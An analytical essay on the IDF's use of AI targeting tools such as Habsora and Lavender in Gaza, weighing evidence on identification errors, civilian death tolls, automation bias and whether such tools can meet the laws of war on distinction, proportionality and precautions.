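District averages can also hide crowded buildings. Suppose a district once had 1,000 residents and 200 remain, so the program shows green for every building in it. If 40 of the 200 have crowded into one house, that house looks as empty as its neighbours. Such errors affect what the IDF strikes and when, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the military as reportedly using digital tools to help determine both.

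In July 2024, Sylvia saw no reason to doubt the accuracy of Israel's collateral damage estimates, given the quality of its intelligence. The soldier's account, published five months later, casts doubt on their accuracy.

The military also did not always know exactly where its target was. The air force bombed some homes after the wanted man had left, and B. told +972 Magazine that it once destroyed four buildings knowing that the target was in one of them. Another source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach the brigade commander Ayman Nofal, though it knew only his approximate location. In the last two cases, the IDF may have identified the right man and hit every point it aimed at.

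### How much better identification can save

Correcting every mistaken identification might prevent few civilian deaths, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the air force carries out 100 strikes, each strike kills its target and five bystanders, and ten of the targets are civilians mistaken for militants. The strikes kill 500 bystanders and ten misidentified targets, or 510 civilians. If perfect software replaced those ten targets with real militants, the strikes would still kill 500 civilians, only 2 percent fewer.

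More lives are saved if officers cancel the ten mistaken strikes and don't replace them. The remaining 90 strikes kill 450 bystanders, and 60 more people survive. Reducing bystander deaths from five to four per strike would save 100 people, even if the ten mistaken strikes still went ahead. So when bombs fall on family homes, the choice of weapon, timing and permitted harm matters more to civilians than the list's error rate.

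The second illustration adds bystanders to the earlier example of a tool that halves the error rate while the number of targets grows tenfold. As strikes increase from 100 to 1,000, wrong targets rise from ten to 50 and total civilian deaths from 510 to 5,050, yet an officer could truthfully say that identification had become twice as accurate.

The second illustration assumes that the tool causes the extra strikes. If the air force would have made 1,000 strikes anyway, at the old error rate, the tool prevented 50 deaths.

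### Did speed come at the expense of accuracy?

Sylvia argues in the RUSI commentary, and again in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. He reasons that, even with the same software, a high threshold for accepting an identification reduces mistakes, while a low one can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. He points to the reported checks of under a minute, the tolerance of a 10 percent error rate, and the number of targets struck, which he thinks was too large for people to have examined each one thoroughly. He also saw no sign that the IDF studied its strikes afterwards and used the results to correct its models, as he believes a careful military would.

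The argument about volume is plausible but indirect, since a large staff with good tools might examine many targets properly. Much of the remaining argument depends on the officers who spoke to +972, and Sylvia acknowledges that nobody can fully check their claims without access to the systems. The IDF later responded to the point about learning, saying in October 2026 that its assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, according to Ben Kimon. It did not say what the reviews found or whether they changed any software.

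In the +972 Magazine essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Even if a tool makes each strike more precise, he writes, it makes many more strikes possible, and "accuracy is not the same as restraint". He cites the army's count of 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days. That is about 430 a day, and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

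The tools probably can't account for all 15,000. The Washington Post reports that Kochavi claimed the system produced 100 targets a day. At that rate, it would have produced 3,500 in those 35 days. Even at the 150 a day that Ynetnews reported early in the war, the total would have been 5,250. The rest presumably came from the target bank built up before the war, from targets that troops and pilots found during the fighting, and from repeat strikes. The Washington Post also reported that the IDF used its existing bank first and turned to Habsora when that ran low.

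Ben Daniel's opening anecdote also complicates his case. He writes that two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel concludes that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. But a government that wanted buildings brought down might have bombed heavily without the tools, and with less idea of what it was hitting.

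### What the death toll can show

The Palestinian news agency WAFA reported that 74,812 Palestinians had been killed in Gaza between October 2023 and 5 December 2026 (*Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*, 2026). Gaza's Health Ministry does not separate civilians from fighters in its count. The IDF long disputed the ministry's figures, but in January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000, as Ben Daniel notes.

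The best-known attempt to separate civilians from militants among the dead uses the IDF's own records. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on an intelligence database that, as of May 2025, listed about 8,900 Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives as killed, 7,330 with certainty and 1,570 as "probably dead". Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 percent of the dead, which the Guardian's text, published in the Irish Examiner as *Revealed*, gives as five out of six.

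Levy, a contributor to the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, argues in *ITV’s ‘Breaking Ranks’* that the subtraction is misleading because it compares fighters whom Israel has identified with an unverifiable total from a ministry run by Hamas. Levy is wrong to say that the 83 percent refers to women and children, since the investigation was about civilians. The objection to the total is also weaker now that Israeli officials have reportedly accepted a similar one. But the point about identified fighters is sound, because any militant whom Israeli intelligence could not name counts as a civilian in this calculation. If the real number of fighters killed was twice the number listed, the civilian share would fall to 66 percent, or about two civilians for each fighter. The 83 percent could also be too low, because the IDF may have listed some civilians as militants and the ministry's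 count may miss bodies under the rubble.

Neither 83 nor 66 percent measures the effect of AI. The toll includes people killed by artillery, in ground fighting, and in air strikes on targets that analysts found without these tools. Hamas fought from tunnels under a crowded city, which would have raised civilian deaths whatever software the IDF used. In October 2023 the IDF also began to target junior militants at home, reportedly accepted more civilian deaths for each of them, and struck far more targets than in 2014, so a comparison between the two wars can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of these other changes.

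The source of an error can be hard to identify even for a single strike. In November 2023 an Israeli aircraft bombed a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls, aged 10 to 14, and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, that other intelligence could have placed a person there, and that people in the target room then decided to strike. The error could have occurred at any of these steps. The military denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

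The claim that AI targeting makes strikes more precise implies a comparison with people doing the same work without the tools. To test whether the tools improve identification, two groups of analysts would need to assess the same suspects from the same intelligence, one group with the tools and one without, and someone would then have to establish which suspects really were militants. Both groups would need the same time and standard of proof, or the result would reflect differences in those instead. Neither the IDF nor anyone outside it has published such a comparison for Habsora or Lavender.

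## Would better tools make the strikes lawful?

More accurate software could help the IDF obey the laws of war, but it can't make a strike lawful on its own. Under those laws, each attack must satisfy three rules, and there is no set error rate that a targeting tool must meet. Distinction allows a military to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires planners to do what is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm.

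Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules most fully. Israel is not a party to it, as noted in *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy. But according to Andersin's *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), all three rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the rules on attacks as very similar in wars between states and wars with armed groups, so the legal classification of the war in Gaza makes little difference here.

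Lawyers judge an attack by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer with good grounds for thinking a house was empty may therefore have acted lawfully even if a family was hiding inside. It is also illegal to launch an attack expecting excessive civilian deaths, even if the bomb fails to explode.

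Error rates still matter because they affect what a commander could have expected. If staff had already found that one in ten people on a list didn't belong there, a commander who knew this could not treat the next mistake as a surprise.

### What software can and cannot supply

Software can help attackers distinguish fighters from civilians, as the law requires, by helping establish who someone is. Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, separates a person's identity from his legal status. Facial recognition may show that the man at a checkpoint is the man in the file, but not whether he is a fighter, because his status depends on what he does. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a rule that Israel's Supreme Court has accepted as customary law.

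In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used the examples of a civilian holding a large piece of metal and a combatant in plain clothes to illustrate how hard it can be to tell civilians from combatants. Doing so takes context and some idea of a person's intentions, and Andersin doubts that programmers can turn these into code. The training data may make this harder. Andersin cites a 2021 report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which found that the IDF lacked data to teach one of its systems what is *not* a target.

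Software can forecast civilian deaths, but the proportionality test also requires judging whether they are excessive, which software can't settle. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Andersin quotes, accepts that planners can calculate civilian losses but asks how anyone could put military advantage on a measurable scale. Five civilian deaths, even if correctly forecast, might be excessive for killing a lookout but acceptable for stopping a crew about to fire rockets at a town. Some lawyers are more optimistic about encoding the test because they see it as an objective assessment of facts. But in a 2020 experiment, legal experts from 11 countries and military officers could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life, so it is unclear whose judgement programmers would encode.

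A forecast can also leave out harm that the law requires planners to consider. Geairon (2026), writing on the Red Cross's law blog, counts indirect and cumulative effects on civilian infrastructure as part of that harm. A program that counts only the people in one building would miss what happens to a neighbourhood after a strike cuts its water supply.

### Why defenders think the tools are lawful

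Defenders point out that no rule forbids decision-support software. The Lieber Institute commentary says Habsora is neither a weapon nor a decision-making system, because commanders may disregard its recommendations and must authorise every target. The UN talks on autonomous weapons therefore don't cover it. Israeli experts cited in the abstract of the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) say the tools are used in the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan's *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024) describes a later review by legal and operational advisers.

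*Beyond the Headlines*, which Mimran and Dahan wrote with two colleagues, treats Habsora as a new means of warfare that ought to undergo a legal review, so it is not a blanket defence of the system. Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons and means of warfare, but it is doubtful that this duty is customary law and so binds Israel.

Defenders can also argue that the law favours using such tools. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, quotes this as part of the duty to verify targets. Andersin suggests that a military with facial recognition may even have to use it.

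This argument holds where the tool improves the check in the conditions where it is used. In Gaza, shadows, awkward camera angles and crowds make false matches likely, and an Israeli officer told the New York Times that facial recognition had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The duty to use available means also favours adding software to existing checks, but it doesn't justify replacing them with software.

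The main defence on civilian deaths is The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a reply to a New York Times investigation. It argues that critics mistake casualty thresholds for quotas. According to the article, the thresholds limit an officer's authority, so an attack within the limit can still be disproportionate and unlawful, and one above it can be lawful.

That account correctly describes how thresholds are supposed to work. Its writers also drew on a visit to Israel, where the IDF briefed them, so they were well placed to learn the official procedure but less likely to hear about departures from it.

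### When does a check count as verification?

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, about a strike in Iran, this duty is the same whatever technology planners use. The critics' best example of a failure to meet it is the reported 20-second check that a suspect was male. Andersin objects that this checks the person's gender, not whether he is a lawful target. Roughly half the people in Gaza are male and most of them are not militants, so a male voice on the phone adds almost no evidence that the man is a militant.

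Better tools would still leave doubt about some people's status. When soldiers are in doubt, they must treat the person as a civilian, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots notes in its discussion of Lavender. The rule doesn't set a percentage for doubt. A rating of 80 out of 100 also doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant, unless staff have tested the scale against people whose status they know.

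Some who take this view of the law do not accept the officers' account of the facts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile that account with the IDF's, and describes a hypothetical model that looks only for men of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. It concludes that killing someone solely on that output would be "reckless and undeniably criminal".

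Wolf argues that it isn't enough to place the tools early in the process, because the duty to verify applies at every stage. People can make a fatal mistake when they decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method of classification, choose the features that mark a member, classify a particular person, or locate him for attack. Wolf says care at one stage is useless if staff are careless at another. He gives the example of planners who correctly establish that a factory is military but order pilots to bomb from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory instead. Likewise, an analyst may be right about a militant, but the bomb may still kill the brother who now carries his phone. On this view, the officers who set Lavender's threshold also had a duty of care, even if they never looked at an individual name.

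It is harder to say how much checking is feasible. Wolf reads "feasible" as allowing a military to weigh the civilian lives a precaution would save against the military disadvantage it would cause. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that spending an hour on each of 100 files would remove eight civilians from the list. The checks would take 100 hours of work, and the real militants could act in the meantime. That burden could be too great if a rocket crew were about to fire. It is much harder to call it too great when the targets are junior men whom the army had seldom pursued before the war, especially when the army created much of the time pressure itself by marking so many people.

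Critics also doubt that analysts can verify a suggestion they don't understand. An analyst who sees only that a man scored highly can't tell whether the score came from a meeting with a commander or from a change of phone, so he can't look for an innocent explanation. The IDF's written procedure requires analysts to examine the basis for a suggestion, which answers this objection only if the software shows them one. Andersin notes that the law doesn't specify how much technical knowledge a commander needs, or whether he must know a tool's error rate.

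Even an analyst with access to the evidence may not examine it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Andersin cites research in which doctors misdiagnosed patients after relying on AI, and other research that found the risk increases under time pressure. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* concedes that the bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting and recommends accounting for it in training. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a 2025 post on the ICRC's law blog, warns that speed and scale increase the risks from bias in the software itself.

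Automation bias makes an officer's signature poor evidence of verification, though it doesn't prove that any particular officer failed to think. A military that relies on human approval as its safeguard has to give people the time and information to reject a strike. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock raised the wider concern that AI can shape how commanders use their discretion when they apply vague standards such as "feasible" and "excessive", which they give meaning through practice.

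Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026. They concluded that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law, according to an interview with them, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). They say that everyone who scores above the chosen threshold becomes a target. If so, the attacks on misidentified civilians were a predictable result of the threshold, and staff could not blame them on one analyst's lapse. But the IDF denies that appearing in Lavender is enough to make anyone a target, so this conclusion depends on a disputed fact.

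### A junior militant at home at night

Suppose software rates a man as very likely to be a junior member of Hamas's military wing. A tracking program reports that he has entered his home at night, where his wife and four children are asleep.

Under the principle of distinction, the family of a man targeted at home are civilians, and the house doesn't become a military objective because he sleeps there. Whether he is a lawful target depends first on whether he belongs to the military wing. If he is really a civil defence worker who resembles militants in the data, an officer who attacks him without proper verification breaks the law. If he does belong to the military wing, the law is disputed. The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, which would include a man asleep in bed. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance applies this only to members whose continuing role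 is to fight. A fighter would be a lawful target under both views, but a cook or clerk employed by the same group might not be under the Red Cross's.

An officer must take precautions to reduce the harm before deciding whether the remaining harm is acceptable. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* argues that militaries must exhaust these obligations before and during the proportionality assessment. The officer should confirm that the man, and not just his phone, is in the house, find out who else is there, and consider a smaller bomb or a different time. A program that can report when a man comes home can presumably also report when he leaves, so it may offer a way to spare the family. Waiting is risky, since he might go into a tunnel or a crowded street. But one officer told +972 Magazine that the army bombed such men at home "without hesitation, as a first option", which suggests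 that nobody was weighing the alternatives.

Proportionality requires the officer to compare five expected civilian deaths with the military advantage of killing one junior man. The Cipher Brief defends high casualties mainly with the example of a Hamas commander, whose death may bring a far greater military advantage than an average fighter's. By the same reasoning, killing a junior man justifies much less harm. His death seems unlikely to justify killing five civilians unless he was about to do something unusually dangerous. Andersin adds that no number fixed in advance can answer the question, because the advantage differs from one attack to the next. Perfect identification would not change this comparison, because the family's deaths would be just as foreseeable.

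### Disagreements about fact and about law

If the officers' accounts are accurate, many of the strikes would have been unlawful even under the defenders' own account of the law. The Cipher Brief says the law requires a separate judgement of proportionality for each attack, but one source told +972 that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If the IDF is right that analysts examined every target and commanders weighed every strike, the critics lose their strongest objections. They could still argue about who counts as a fighter, how much doubt is tolerable and how many deaths are excessive, but lawyers argued about those questions long before Lavender.

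Ben Daniel contends that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Judging attacks one at a time also has a weakness, because a file for every target can show that staff followed a procedure but not that they exercised judgement. To find out whether they did, an investigator would need to know what each officer saw, how long he spent on it and how often he refused to approve a target.

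UN experts issued a statement on 15 April 2024, cited in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), whose title deplores the use of "purported AI" to commit "domicide", the mass destruction of homes. Such statements carry political weight but are not legal judgments. Governments have also begun to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons. For UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommended steps to promote compliance with the law and protect civilians.

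It remains unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether it is programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors, and find that existing law does not handle such cases well. Defenders answer that the commander is responsible because he makes the decision. *Beyond the Headlines* makes this argument, but concedes that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology.
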